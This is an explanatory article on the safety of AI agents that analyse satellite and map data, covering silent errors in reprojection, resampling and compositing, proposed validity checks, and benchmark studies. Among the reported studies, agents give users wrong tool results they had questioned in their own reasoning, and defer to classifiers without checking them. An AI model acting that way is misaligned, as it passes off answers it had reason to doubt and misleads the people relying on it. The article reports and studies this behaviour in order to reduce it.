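# Safety and trustworthiness of AI agents that work on satellite and mapping data

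## What remote-sensing agents are and what they can act on

Earth observation (EO) is the measurement of the Earth's surface and atmosphere from satellites or aircraft. Governments, companies and aid organisations use it to follow deforestation, estimate harvests, map floods and find damaged buildings after an earthquake. To turn raw measurements into an answer, a trained analyst usually has to find suitable images, correct them, line them up with each other, measure something and draw a map. A remote-sensing agent is a language model that carries out these steps. It plans them, calls geospatial tools or writes code, and uses the results to choose what to do next.

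A remote-sensing agent lets someone who has never used mapping software ask a question in ordinary words and get back a number or a map. That person would find it hard to notice if the result were wrong. Some errors are analytical, such as comparing images from the wrong dates. Others happen because people give these agents access to live systems, where a mistake can lead to an unwanted purchase.

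### Satellite and map data

A satellite image is a grid of numbers. Each number, or pixel, is a measurement of one patch of ground, and the width of that patch is the ground resolution. The European Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-metre pixels in their sharpest bands, small enough to show a field or a wide river but not a car. The best commercial satellites have a resolution well under a metre.

Optical sensors record reflected sunlight and split it into spectral bands, which are ranges of wavelength, some of them invisible to the eye. Bands help to tell materials apart. Open water absorbs almost all near-infrared light, for instance, while healthy plants reflect it strongly. Analysts exploit the contrast with a simple ratio, the normalised difference water index:

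NDWI = (green − near-infrared) / (green + near-infrared)

On the normalized difference water index (NDWI), a water pixel that reflects 8% of green light and 2% of near-infrared scores 0.6, while a crop pixel that reflects 8% of green and 40% of near-infrared scores about −0.67. As a common rule of thumb, analysts treat values above zero as water.

Optical sensors fail under cloud and at night. Radar sensors send out their own microwave pulses and record the echo, so they work in both conditions. *Agentic AI in Remote Sensing*, a survey by Alipour Talemi, Boone and Afghah (2026), gives radar's ability to show a scene through cloud as one reason for combining sensors. But radar images are harder to read. Calm water looks dark because it reflects the pulse away from the satellite, and a runway or a stretch of dry sand can look dark for similar reasons.

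Timing also limits the data. Revisit time is the interval between chances to image the same place. For a pair of Sentinel-2 satellites, it is about five days at the equator, and a flood can rise and drain in that time. Alipour Talemi and colleagues point out that designers trade off resolution, revisit frequency and the width of the strip a sensor covers.

Image grids are a kind of map data called raster data. Vector data consists of points, lines and polygons with coordinates, such as wells, roads and property boundaries. An area of interest (AOI), the polygon that a search, order or analysis covers, is also vector data. To lay a polygon over an image, software needs the coordinate reference system (CRS) of each. A CRS is the rule that ties a dataset's coordinates to places on the Earth. One widely used CRS, EPSG:4326, uses degrees of latitude and longitude. Others use metres within a limited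 zone. The difference matters when measuring areas, because a degree of longitude spans about 111 kilometres at the equator but only about 56 at 60 degrees north.

Reprojection converts data from one coordinate reference system (CRS) to another. For a raster, it also involves resampling, in which software computes pixel values for a new grid. The original values may be impossible to recover from the result.

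### From a question to a map

Feng, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Earth-Agent*, describe the working cycle of such an agent formally. The agent has a goal, g, and a memory of everything so far:

mₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

Each a is a tool call, one request to a program or online service together with its arguments. Each o is an observation, usually the output that came back. The next call comes from a probability distribution that depends on the goal and the memory:

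aₜ ∼ π(aₜ | g, mₜ)

The language model serves as π. Its output goes to a tool, the tool's result goes into the memory, and the cycle repeats until a stopping condition is met. The full sequence of calls and results is the trajectory. In this formulation, the language model has no direct access to the true state of the data, meaning the files and their pixel values, and works only from what the tools return. Earth-Agent has 104 tools for jobs such as computing indices, estimating land surface temperature, detecting objects, finding trends and masking clouds. Its developers' 248 test tasks take 5.4 steps on average.

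Take an invented request: "How much land did last week's flood cover around this town?" A sound trajectory could run as follows.

1. The agent sends the town's name to a geocoding tool, which turns place names into coordinates. A polygon comes back and becomes the AOI.
2. It searches an image archive for that polygon and those dates. Cloud covers nearly all of the optical images, but a radar satellite passed twelve days before the flood and again at its peak.
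3. Given that result, the agent drops the optical images and downloads the two radar scenes.
4. It reprojects both scenes to one CRS in metres and resamples them to one grid, so that a given pixel covers the same ground in each.
5. A water-detection tool marks the water in both. Removing the earlier water from the later leaves the newly flooded land, without the river itself.
6. The agent reads the pixel size from the image's metadata and multiplies. If 240,000 pixels are newly wet and each measures 10 by 10 metres, the flood covered 24 square kilometres.
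7. It draws the map and writes a sentence to go with it.

*Agentic AI for Remote Sensing* (Munir, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) also uses flood area as an example. It compares a valid sequence much like the one above with another that produces a plausible figure despite mismatched dates, operations in the wrong order, a CRS mismatch and a faulty unit conversion. In the example above, wrongly assuming 20-metre pixels at step 6 would turn 24 square kilometres into 96, and the multiplication would still run without an error. This is why the paper calls an EO agent a "geospatial state updater". Geospatial state means the current data together with its coordinate system, resolution, extent, dates, sensor and history. Most steps change some part of this state, and every later step inherits the change.

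An image classifier does far less than an agent: it takes one image and returns one label from a fixed list, perhaps "flooded" or "not flooded". It can misread the image, but a person has already chosen the place, the date and the sensor. A fixed processing script runs many steps in the order its programmer wrote, so an analyst can check that order once and reuse the script for years. If the optical images are cloudy, a script without a branch for that case either halts or processes them as if they were clear.

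An agent could switch to radar at step 3 because nobody had fixed the sequence of steps in advance. This also makes the agent harder to check, since a second run of the same request may follow different steps, and one good result gives limited assurance about the next. Agents still use classifiers and scripts as tools.

### From single models to agents

Munir and colleagues describe the developments that led to remote-sensing agents. Over the past decade, researchers trained deep networks for one task each, such as classifying land cover or detecting ships and buildings. They then built foundation models, large networks that learn general features from unlabelled imagery and that developers adapt to many tasks. In parallel, vision-language models such as GeoChat let users ask questions about a satellite image in words.

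Those models did little more than answer questions about the images they were given. Feng and colleagues report that most handled only ordinary colour pictures, took one or a few images at a time, reasoned in one or two steps and could not use outside scientific software. A flood estimate like the one above requires other types of imagery, more images, more reasoning steps and scientific software.

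The first agents connected a language model to existing image tools. Remote Sensing ChatGPT, published in 2024, used ChatGPT to call separate models for classification, detection and segmentation (outlining regions in an image). Change-Agent, from the same year, compared images of one place at two dates. RS-Agent had 18 tools, including ones for damage assessment and for detecting objects in radar images. Alipour Talemi and colleagues also describe systems that divide the work among several agents. In ShapefileGPT, one agent breaks a request into subtasks and another carries them out on vector files.

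Autonomy aboard satellites has a separate history that began long before language models could plan. *Fast Instinct, Slow Reason* (2026), a paper on tracking moving objects in satellite video, cites 2005 work on autonomous flight software for NASA's Earth Observing One satellite.

### Four kinds of effect

The harm an agent can do depends heavily on what its tools can change. Two agents may run the same language model in the same loop, and one can at worst give a bad answer while the other can spend a budget. Agents fall into four groups by their effect on the world, and the systems in them are at different stages of maturity.

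**Some agents only read data.** They query existing datasets and return an answer, without changing anything outside the conversation. One public example is Global Nature Watch, from Land & Carbon Lab, an initiative convened by the World Resources Institute (WRI) and the Bezos Earth Fund. Users can ask in plain language about forests, croplands or carbon, and the platform draws on more than 80 peer-reviewed datasets, according to *Global Nature Watch Turns Data into Environmental Intelligence* (2025), the launch announcement from Development Seed, which helped build it. The language model passes the analysis to deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input. People can already use the system, though WRI's *Global Nature Watch* webinar notice calls it experimental and "currently in preview". In July 2026 Global Forest Watch (2026), an established forest-monitoring service,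 announced that it was taking the Global Nature Watch name, which may lead users to trust the chat answers as they trusted the older maps.

**Producing maps and alerts that people rely on.** These agents have their effect through human decisions, such as where to send boats or whom to evacuate. Whether an output belongs here or under reading depends on how it is used. A chat answer belongs here once a ministry copies the figure into a disaster report. The clearest examples in this group are prototypes and plans. *Beyond detection* (2026) presents a system for wildfires and floods in which one agent forms a quick hypothesis from satellite data, specialised agents examine it, and a last agent issues the alert. Its developers ran it on the engineering model of a computer already in orbit, with representative data and no live emergency. The European Space Agency (ESA) is planning a larger system,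 a "World Agentic Engine" whose main pilot would support national forest monitoring and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. In spring 2026 ESA Φ-lab, the agency's innovation laboratory, was still preparing the call for bids.

**Changing shared records or spending money.** An edit to a public map reaches everyone who uses it, and a purchase may be final. Since July 2026, SkyFi, a seller of satellite imagery, has let customers order images through assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, and the charges to their accounts cannot be reversed (SkyFi, 2026).

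**Directing a satellite.** Tasking means ordering a satellite to take a new image of a chosen place. A customer's agent can already do this indirectly by buying a new capture, so one action can belong to two groups. Agents aboard the satellite are at the demonstration stage. *NAVI-Orbital* (2026) reports a first run in orbit on 16 April 2026, in which a vision-language model on the satellite described images and operators could change what it looked for with a plain-English prompt.

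### The Berlin workshop

ESA and NASA held their first international workshop on foundation models for Earth observation in May 2025, with more than 850 participants, most of them online. ESA Φ-lab and the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD) held the first "Agentic AI for Earth Observation" workshop in Berlin from 19 to 21 October 2026, with more than 500 attendees.

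BIFOLD's workshop announcement, *Agentic AI for Earth Observation*, covered agents on the ground that tune data processing and start new analyses by themselves. It also covered agents in orbit that would plan missions, choose targets and cooperate between satellites, which it presented as future capabilities. The prototypes that attendees could try had a narrower range. ESA Φ-lab's *Five takeaways from the Agentic AI for Earth Observation workshop* reports that the field is moving into practice and names working prototypes for monitoring infrastructure, inspecting crops, discovering objects without labelled examples and searching image archives by description or similarity. These all find or interpret images, and none is described as buying anything or commanding a spacecraft.

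ESA Φ-lab also called for agents to have the "right" autonomy instead of the maximum. It argued that people should delegate decisions to an agent where autonomous action brings value, and keep human oversight, rigorous scientific evaluation and built-in limits where the task needs them. It added that an agent must be able to stop or hand a task on at the proper point, and that more agents and tool calls do not necessarily improve the result. It also wanted provenance, the record of which scenes, dates, tools and settings produced a result, to cover the whole workflow from the original data onwards.

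Development Seed's *Agents with Constraints* (2026), published three days before the workshop opened, similarly concluded from the company's own experiments that more freedom does not necessarily make an agent better. The company's developers often get more predictable behaviour by restricting an agent's tools, specifying its output format, or choosing a smaller model for a specific job. They prefer small, focused tools to letting an agent write and run code freely, because small tools are easier to control and maintain.

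## Processing errors that produce no error message

A geospatial tool raises an error when it cannot run, for instance because a file is missing or an argument has the wrong type. If it can process its inputs, it returns a result, even when the operation makes no sense for those data. For example, software can count and average the pixel values of an image in the wrong coordinate system, because the image is still a grid of numbers. A silent error is a wrong result from a step that finished without reporting a fault.

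*From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such error from a controlled test by Zhou and colleagues, in which an agent analysed the water balance of large river basins. Grid cells on a coast are partly sea, so the calculation has to weight each cell by its fraction of land. The agent left out this weighting, but its code still ran. The result looked professional, and its numbers were only a few per cent off, too little for someone to notice by eye. The agent had the descriptions of the data, and its script had even located the variable that holds the cell areas, but nothing forced it to use this information.

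Kuznetsov and colleagues also catalogued 28 incidents from four agent systems that their own group operates, though the catalogue does not show how often such errors occur. In one incident, a pipeline subtracted a baseline from a model's projection of future climate and treated the difference as climate change. The baseline came from a different source, a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with a model, so part of the difference was the first model's systematic bias. Both datasets were correct and properly documented, and the mistake was found only when someone reviewed the work.

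### One flood, three wrong areas

Processing errors can be large even when they produce no error message. Suppose that in March a river floods exactly 10 km² of farmland at 50 degrees north, and an agent has to measure the flooded area from satellite images taken before and during the flood.

The agent might reproject both images to Web Mercator, the coordinate reference system (CRS) behind most online maps. Its coordinates are in metres, so it looks suitable for measuring. But Web Mercator stretches distances by 1/cos(latitude) in both directions, and areas by the square of that. The cosine of 50 degrees is 0.643, which gives:

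10 km² × 1/0.643² ≈ 24.2 km²

The agent would get this figure by counting wet pixels correctly and multiplying by the pixel size written in the file.

In another run, the agent uses a suitable CRS but resamples the images to a 20-metre grid. The flood covers 25,000 pixels of 400 m² each, or 10 km². If a later step still uses the 10-metre pixel area of 100 m², the calculated flood area is 2.5 km².

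The third mistake is using a "before" image from the wrong season. Suppose meltwater fills 3 km² of low meadows every spring. If the "before" image comes from the previous August, when the meadows were dry, subtracting it removes the river but not the meadows, and the agent reports 13 km².

All three results are ordinary sizes for a river flood, so a user who did not know the answer would have no reason to reject any of them. If the agent made all three mistakes in one run, they would partly cancel, giving 13 × 2.42 / 4 ≈ 7.9 km². This is closer to the true area than the result of any single mistake, and a test that accepted answers within 25% would mark the run as correct.

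Analysts often encounter these errors in their work. *GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 349 tasks built from questions that practitioners posted on a public forum. Before any agent attempted the tasks, experts marked the known pitfalls in each, including possible CRS misalignment in 244 tasks and unit mismatches in 47. These marks predicted where agents failed, and CRS misalignment and faulty geometry hurt performance most. Agents also got shapes right far more reliably than the numbers attached to them.

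### Five assumptions behind general agent designs

Munir and colleagues argue that these failures follow from the way people build general-purpose agents. They identify five assumptions, usually unstated, behind such designs. These assumptions are often reasonable when an agent browses the web or writes code, but each one fails in common map operations.

The order in which an agent calls its tools can change the result, so it is wrong to assume that tools act independently of earlier steps. Suppose an agent resamples an image by merging four 10-metre pixels into one 20-metre pixel. Three are like the water pixel in the NDWI example above, which scored 0.6, and one is like the crop pixel, which scored −0.67. If the agent computes the index first and then averages, the merged pixel scores 0.28 and counts as water. If it averages the bands first, near-infrared is 11.5% and green is 8%, so the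 index is −0.18 and the pixel counts as dry land. The agent calls the same two tools in both cases, but along a ragged shoreline, where many pixels are mixed, the order of the calls changes where the edge of the flood appears on the map.

General designs also treat actions as reversible. A web agent can often go back a page, and a coding agent can correct a line and run the program again. But once four pixels have been merged into one, no tool can work out from the merged pixel's score which of the four were water. Reprojection can also lose the original values. Munir and colleagues call such operations partly irreversible. An agent that has kept the original scenes can still start again, but it must first notice that something is wrong.

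An agent relies on feedback from its environment to notice errors, but compositing can go wrong without producing any such feedback. Compositing combines several images of one place into one, usually to remove clouds. A common method takes the median value of each pixel over a period. If a flood appears in two of a month's six usable images, the median at every flooded pixel is dry. The tool then returns a clean, complete image without the flood and reports success, because it ran correctly with the arguments it was given.

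Aggregation, which reduces many pixels to one total or average, undermines another assumption designers make, that a mistake shows up near the step that caused it. If a rainfall file records missing values as zero and a tenth of the values are missing, a district's average comes out 10% too low, and nobody can tell from the average which pixels were wrong. *GISclaw* (2026) reports how hard such errors can be to trace. In one task, a helper tool loaded an image as a flat grid instead of a stack of bands. When the agent asked for a band, it received a row of pixels, and the calculation continued without an exception. GPT-5.4 spent 35 rounds diagnosing "wrong values" without finding the cause. After the developers corrected the helper, the same model succeeded in three rounds.

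The last unsafe assumption is that an agent can judge its own work by internal signs such as consistent reasoning or agreement between attempts. An agent that rechecks the Web Mercator calculation will find that the incorrect area of 24.2 km² follows correctly from the pixel count and pixel size, and a second run may well agree with the first. Munir and colleagues warn that an agent trained on its own critiques may similarly settle on a workflow that is stable but wrong.

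The paper infers these assumptions from published designs. It is less convincing when it treats Earth observation as a special case, since programmers in every field encounter code that runs and returns a wrong number. Map data even have an advantage, because the file's metadata usually include much of what a check needs, such as the coordinate reference system (CRS), the pixel size and the date.

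### A record of the data and two checks

The memory of Earth-Agent, described above, is a sequence of tool calls and their outputs. Munir and colleagues propose that an agent also keep an explicit record of the geospatial state:

sₜ = (xₜ, cₜ, rₜ, eₜ, τₜ, mₜ, uₜ, pₜ, hₜ)

- x is the data in hand, such as an image or a flood outline.
- c, r and e are its CRS, resolution and spatial extent.
- τ is the time window and m the type of sensor.
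- u describes the uncertainty.
- p is the provenance and h the history of tool calls.

An action is a tool κ together with its arguments θ:

aₜ = (κₜ, θₜ)

Running the tool produces a new state, sₜ₊₁. For example, when the agent resamples the flood images, r changes from 10 to 20 metres and h gains an entry. The model treats the new state as partly random because sensor noise or an uncertain cloud mask can affect the result.

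The proposal places one check before each step and another after it. The check before the step, g, decides whether the action is admissible at all. It equals 1 only if six conditions hold together:

g(sₜ, aₜ) = 1 if φ_crs ∧ φ_ext ∧ φ_res ∧ φ_temp ∧ φ_mod ∧ φ_prov

The conditions are valid coordinate information, enough spatial coverage, compatible resolutions, data for the necessary dates, the right kind of sensor and consistent provenance. Checking them would stop an agent from computing NDWI on a radar image, which has no green band.

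The check after the step, V, grades the change from the old state to the new one:

V(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) = λ_geom ν_geom + λ_temp ν_temp + λ_phys ν_phys + λ_prov ν_prov + λ_stat ν_stat

Each ν is a score between 0 and 1, and each λ is a weight. The geometric score covers CRS compatibility and the alignment of pixel grids. The temporal score covers the time window and whether a before-and-after pair comes from comparable seasons. The physical score covers units and possible ranges of values, the provenance score covers traceability, and the statistical score covers signs of unreliable output. Dividing V by the sum of the weights gives an overall score between 0 and 1.

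How the two checks would handle the invented flood depends on how strictly someone writes the rules:

| Mistake | Reported area | Check before the step | Check after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area measured in Web Mercator | 24.2 km² | Passes: the CRS is valid | Passes if the rule only compares the two layers; fails if area calculations require an equal-area CRS |
| 20-metre pixels counted as 10-metre pixels | 2.5 km² | Fails if the rule compares the argument with the recorded resolution | Fails if the rule recalculates the area from the recorded resolution |
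| "Before" image from August | 13 km² | Passes: an image exists for each date | Fails if the rule compares seasons |

Web Mercator is the most troublesome case. An agent could follow every step of Munir and colleagues' valid flood workflow with both layers in Web Mercator and still report an incorrect area of 24.2 km². To catch this mistake, someone has to add an explicit rule that area calculations need a CRS that at least approximately preserves area.

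A wrong pixel size is the easiest error to catch because the state already holds the correct value. A check can compare the argument with that value, but this works only if every tool updates the state. If a resampling tool returned only a grid of numbers and left r at 10 metres, the check would compare the wrong argument with an equally wrong value and find no error.

In a weighted sum, good scores can also outweigh a bad one. With equal weights, a step that fails completely on geometry and passes everything else scores 0.8. Munir and colleagues suggest accepting steps whose score reaches a threshold, but they do not specify the threshold or the weights. With a threshold of 0.75, the step would pass even though the area could be wrong by any factor. An implementer could avoid this by stopping the run when any check fails.

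Neither check would detect that the agent had measured the wrong town, because the images would still align, the dates would still match, and the area would be correct for that town. Geocoding tools do make errors of this kind without reporting them. *Wrong yet Confident* (2026) tested three of them on 24,501 delivery locations in Bayamón, Puerto Rico. It used a round trip, which converts a location and then converts the result back, and should end close to the starting point. Of the 13,221 addresses that Google's geocoder resolved, 10.0% ended more than 2 km away, with no error signal. This rate was 20 times that of the other commercial service and 250 times that of the community-run one, so it applies only to Google's geocoder in Bayamón. A tool could run the same test automatically before an agent accepts an area of interest.

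*Agentic AI for Remote Sensing* is a position paper that proposes and argues for these checks but does not build or test them. Evidence on whether they work has to come from systems that others have built.

### Trials of related checks

The simplest safeguard is to show the agent a tool's error messages and let it try again. *GeoAgentBench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps on 53 spatial analysis tasks, with 117 working tools. The tasks took 6.7 tool calls on average and 17 at most. The study tested seven language models in four agent designs. One design wrote a complete plan and carried it out without adjusting to what happened, while another chose each step after seeing the result of the last. A vision-language model compared the finished maps with reference maps and scored them out of 100.

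Agents that could not adjust as they worked scored below 4 with every model, even though several of them picked mostly the right tools. The best model scored 78 when it reacted to each result, and 79 in Yu and colleagues' own design, which combines a plan with step-by-step reaction. (The paper's text calls this model Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its results tables list Claude 3.5.) Error messages clearly matter a great deal, but they help only with faults that produce a message, and the Web Mercator calculation produces none.

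Yu and colleagues also measured parameter accuracy, the share of reference steps for which the agent's last attempt used the right tool with equivalent arguments. The highest accuracy in any design was 54%. The run with the best maps scored 46%, so maps could look largely right while more than half of the steps behind them differed from the reference. Some of those steps may have been valid alternatives, since the benchmark compares each run with one standard workflow, but a good-looking map is still weak evidence that the arguments were right.

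A stronger safeguard is to record what each tool requires and what it changes. *CangLing-KnowFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives every tool a list of preconditions and effects. One tool may follow another only if the earlier tool's effects satisfy the later tool's preconditions. This resembles g, except that a language model judges whether they match, whereas a rule could compare two CRS codes exactly. The agent also draws on 1,008 workflow templates that experts wrote for 162 kinds of task.

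In an example of detecting building changes, an agent without templates skipped a preparation step and passed badly prepared images to the detection tool. A second agent responded to the poor result by trying a different detection model, but never restored the missing step. CangLing-KnowFlow included the step because it was in its template.

With Claude 4 Sonnet, the full system succeeded on 96.1% of the simpler tasks in its developers' benchmark. The rate fell to 88.7% without the templates and to 91.5% without repairs during the run, so the templates contributed more than the repairs. Repairs begin only when a tool returns an error or its output misses a preset quality measure, which means a silent error that the measure does not cover does not trigger one.

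The 96.1% figure also overstates the system's performance, because the developers built the benchmark from the same 162 kinds of task as the template library. On ThinkGeo, an outside benchmark with different tools, the system succeeded on 20.3% of tasks, which was about twice the rate of the simpler agents in the comparison but far too low to rely on.

*HiRS-Agent* (Mu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing V. After each step, a manager agent checks that the output has the required fields, serves the current sub-goal, and is physically, spectrally and statistically plausible. It marks the step as pass, uncertain or fail. An uncertain result leads to a repeat or another method, and a failure leads to a new plan.

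Mu and colleagues measured the check's effect in both test modes of Earth-Bench, the 248-task benchmark that accompanies Earth-Agent. Adding the check to a plain agent raised its accuracy from 16.5% to 35.9% in one mode and from 20.2% to 31.5% in the other. Removing it from the full system, which also had specialist agents for different stages of the work, lowered accuracy by only 4.0 and 2.8 percentage points, or about ten and seven tasks. Differences that small could change if the experiment were repeated. The check seems to help most when an agent has little other structure to guide it.

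The experiment provides limited evidence about silent errors for two reasons. The manager and the specialists are the same small language model with different instructions, so if the model fails to account for Web Mercator inflating areas when acting as a specialist, it will probably miss the mistake as the manager too. This is close to the self-evaluation that Munir and colleagues warn against. The accuracy figures also do not separate silent errors from badly formed tool calls, which the check repairs too.

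*GeoForge* (Xiao, Zhong et al., 2026) puts the rules in the agent's instructions instead. The agent must check spatial coverage, date alignment and the meaning of its parameters before it aggregates any data. It also receives workflows and lessons saved from earlier tasks. With GPT-5, accuracy on Earth-Bench was 74.3%, compared with 63.2% for Earth-Agent, but the share of correct arguments fell from 25.9% to 22.2%. That share also fell with two of the other four models and rose with two. The agents chose better workflows and reached more correct answers, but their arguments, where a wrong CRS or pixel size would enter, did not reliably improve.

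According to *RSure-Agent* (2026), remote-sensing agents still depend mainly on feedback and rule checks for reliable execution, but many of their tools return uncertain readings of the ground. A water detector that mistakes dry sand for a flood can therefore make the final result wrong even when every processing step was valid.

### When a fixed script is better

Munir and colleagues recommend that agents call fixed operators for processing steps that depend on consistent execution and involve no real decision. These steps include correcting images for the atmosphere, calibrating sensors, reprojecting to a CRS that someone has already chosen, computing vegetation indices, cutting images into tiles, and running a trained detector over a large archive. Treating them as tasks for an agent adds complexity without improving the analysis. The agent's own work is to choose the sensor, the area,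 the period and the method.

They also consider an agent premature where nobody can check its intermediate results against anything outside the system, for example because no reference data exist or because an error would surface only much later. The remedy is to build a way to check them first.

The test by Zhou and colleagues supports the case for fixed operators. When they restricted the same language models to a catalogue of validated tools, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose from about 5% to 82%. The test had only seven tasks, all in hydrology, and Kuznetsov and colleagues caution that the size of the effect comes from a single study. Results also had to match the reference exactly, which may have penalised freely written code for harmless numerical differences. Even if the true gain is much smaller, it came from changing the tools and not the model. The repair that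 ended GPT-5.4's 35 failed rounds in *GISclaw* was also a change to the tools and not the model.

Fixed scripts can contain silent errors too, and people also forget to weight grid cells. Kuznetsov and colleagues worry that an agent can repeat one mistake across a thousand analyses without a colleague looking at any of them, and a faulty script can do the same. An analyst who finds the fault in a script can fix it for all later runs, but an agent that writes new code each time may weight the cells in one run and not in the next.

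In the invented flood example, a developer could prevent the 24.2 km² and 2.5 km² results by writing an area tool that always converts the flood outline to an equal-area CRS and reads the pixel size from the file. This would work if the agent couldn't change either setting and the file's metadata were correct. The agent would still have to choose the "before" image, because the right date depends on the river, the season and the available images, and that choice would need a separate check.

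## Wrong readings from tools that report success

An area tool with the right CRS and pixel size will calculate the area of a set of pixels correctly, but a trained model is usually needed to identify which pixels are water. A detector draws boxes around objects, a segmenter marks the pixels that belong to something (its output is a mask), and a counter returns a number. These models learn from labelled examples and give estimates, so one can run without error on suitable data and still mark a shadow as a lake. A tool observation is what such a tool reports about the ground, such as an object's class, a count or an area.

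*Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026), a review of twelve agent benchmark studies, cites a result that helps separate these mistakes from bad planning. The result comes from DORA, a benchmark of 515 disaster-response tasks that includes expert sequences of tool calls. With the same perception tools that the agents use, the expert sequences answer only 80.5% of the tasks correctly. Since an expert chose the steps, the tools are the most likely cause of the remaining errors.

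### From a misread image to a wrong answer

*RSure-Agent* measures how far such mistakes travel once an agent is in charge. Its developers examined 1,229 trajectories: 248 from Earth-Bench, 436 from ThinkGeo and 545 from TerraLogic, a benchmark of long chains of spatial reasoning. They counted an observation as wrong if the tool reported no fault but its output disagreed with the benchmark's reference facts. They then calculated three rates:

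- Dependence rate = tasks that use at least one tool observation / all tasks
- Error rate = tasks with at least one wrong observation / tasks that use one
- Propagation rate = tasks where the agent adopts a wrong observation and gives a wrong answer that matches it / tasks with a wrong observation

Multiplying the three gives the share of all tasks that end up wrong in this way. For Earth-Bench, that is 0.887 × 0.227 × 0.820 ≈ 0.17.

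| Benchmark | Agent and model | Dependence | Error | Propagation | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth-Bench | Earth-Agent, GPT-5 | 88.7% | 22.7% | 82.0% | about 17% |
| ThinkGeo | ThinkGeo-Agent, GPT-4o | 91.7% | 41.3% | 91.5% | about 35% |
| TerraLogic | HieraPlan, GPT-4o | 88.1% | 39.8% | 93.2% | about 33% |

Earth-Agent's published accuracy with GPT-5 is 65.6%. If it did equally well in these runs, the agent had adopted a wrong observation in about half of the cases it got wrong. The lower share on Earth-Bench could be due to the language model, the agent's design or the tasks, because all three differ between the rows. Both language models are old by late 2026.

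The definition of a wrong observation also covers some of the processing errors in the previous section. One Earth-Bench task was to find the trend in annual mean surface temperature over the Ganges Delta. Earth-Agent gave the trend tool only one image per year, always from 1 January, and got a rise of 0.58 K a year. Using all 161 images gave a fall of 1.45 K a year, though neither trend was statistically significant. The tool calculated correctly, but from a poor selection of images. Misread images therefore probably account for somewhat less than the shares in the table.

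### Agents seldom question a tool

Experiments outside Earth observation suggest why the propagation rates are so high. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave small language models a trained classifier as a tool for sorting research papers by subject. With the largest model (7 billion parameters), the agent's answer matched the classifier's in 97.6 to 99.2% of cases. The agent could also request a score that flags likely classifier errors, but in 83% of queries it made only one tool call and accepted the label without checking the score. Deference grew with model size, from 60% agreement at 1.5 billion parameters to 98% at 7 billion.

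More capable models have the same weakness, though in a less extreme form. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by altering what their tools returned. On average, the agents repeated a plausible wrong result in 68.0% of web searches, 40.1% of summaries from another agent and 35.5% of calculations. The GPT models could solve 85 to 94% of the arithmetic problems without a tool, but they abandoned about half or more of those correct answers when the code executor returned a wrong number. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted the wrong result about half of the time. Some agents questioned a result in their reasoning, and even wrote down the correct answer, but still gave the user the wrong one. When instructed to verify results, agents repeated fewer wrong ones from all three tools, and the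 instructions did little harm when the tool was right.

Agents that can see the image may resist wrong tool outputs more. *ToolGate* (2026) studied agents that answer questions about pictures and found that a wrong tool output overturned a correct visual judgement in 43 of 309 cases, or 13.9%. The labels behind this figure are rough, since two automatic annotation runs disagreed on 35% of the cases. An agent can count three aircraft in a photograph and notice that the tool found five. It can't estimate a surface temperature or the area of an irregular lake in the same way, so on many satellite tasks it has nothing to check the tool's figure against.

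### Checking a reading before the agent uses it

One task in *RSure-Agent* asks for the total area of the small vehicles in an image. The segmenter ran normally, but its mask covered a swimming pool as well as the vehicles, so the area tool returned 506.6 m². After another segmentation model refined the mask, the area came to 34.17 m², within the accepted range of 29.40 to 35.94 m².

The first figure was almost 15 times too large, but it is not absurd. A car covers roughly 8 m², so 506.6 m² would suit a car park with about 60 cars. The admissibility checks in the previous section would pass it too, because the image, its resolution and the order of the steps were all suitable. To find the mistake, something has to compare the mask with the picture. RSure-Agent does this after each tool call, before the result reaches the agent:

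1. The tool returns process evidence with its reading. The evidence covers the origin of the result (the detector's weights, its thresholds, the sensor and the resolution), the intermediate results (outlines, confidence scores and pixel counts) and signs of whether the result is usable, such as a mask of valid pixels. If the data are too poor, the tool must report "insufficient" and a reason instead of an estimate.
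2. An ordinary program runs deterministic checks. The tool must have reported success, the required evidence must be present and valid, and the call must not repeat an earlier one. The vehicle mask passed.
3. The system looks up the task-tool reliability prior, a score for how well this tool, in this configuration, has done on this type of task before.
4. A verifier examines the image, the question, the reading, the evidence and the score. It is the same language model as the agent, but it works in a separate context and does not see the agent's earlier reasoning. It accepts the reading, asks for more evidence or rejects it.
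5. Only accepted readings enter the agent's memory as observations. A request for evidence allows up to three follow-up calls, within a limit of ten tool calls for the whole task. The model then writes its final answer in a fresh context that contains only the accepted readings and any reference material it has retrieved.

In the vehicle task, the verifier saw that the mask lay over a pool, refused the area and prompted the refinement.

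The reliability prior comes from a simple count:

r̂(z, v) = (n_valid + 1) / (n + 2)

Here z is the task type, v is the tool configuration, n is the total number of past calls, and n_valid is the number of those calls that ran properly in tasks with a correct final answer. Eight valid calls out of 26 would give a score of 9/28, or 0.32. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator keeps a short record from scoring exactly 0 or 1, and the system ignores any record of fewer than eight calls. The verifier is stricter when the score is low, but it doesn't accept missing evidence even when the score is high.

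The developers built the prior by running an agent with GPT-4o on 1,200 separate tasks, which produced 10,795 tool calls. One configuration for counting objects scored 0.975, while the tool's change-detection mode scored 0.321 on change-detection tasks. These scores are crude because the credit for every call in a task depends on whether the final answer is correct. A segmenter can lose credit for a perfect outline of a lake if the agent then picks the wrong unit, or gain credit for a bad mask if the agent guesses correctly.

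### Gains, costs and what still gets through

The developers compared the system with the same GPT-5 agent without the verifier or the prior. With both added, the propagation rate fell from 95.5% to 69.6% on Earth-Bench, from 93.4% to 71.2% on ThinkGeo and from 96.8% to 75.5% on TerraLogic. The starting rates differ from those in the earlier table because this is a different agent.

Each rate covers only the tasks in which that version of the agent met a wrong observation, so the fall does not directly show how many answers the system rescued. The accuracy figures are more modest:

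| Version | ThinkGeo | Earth-Bench | TerraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither verifier nor prior | 21.1% | 64.9% | 26.4% |
| Verifier only | 22.5% | 66.9% | 29.7% |
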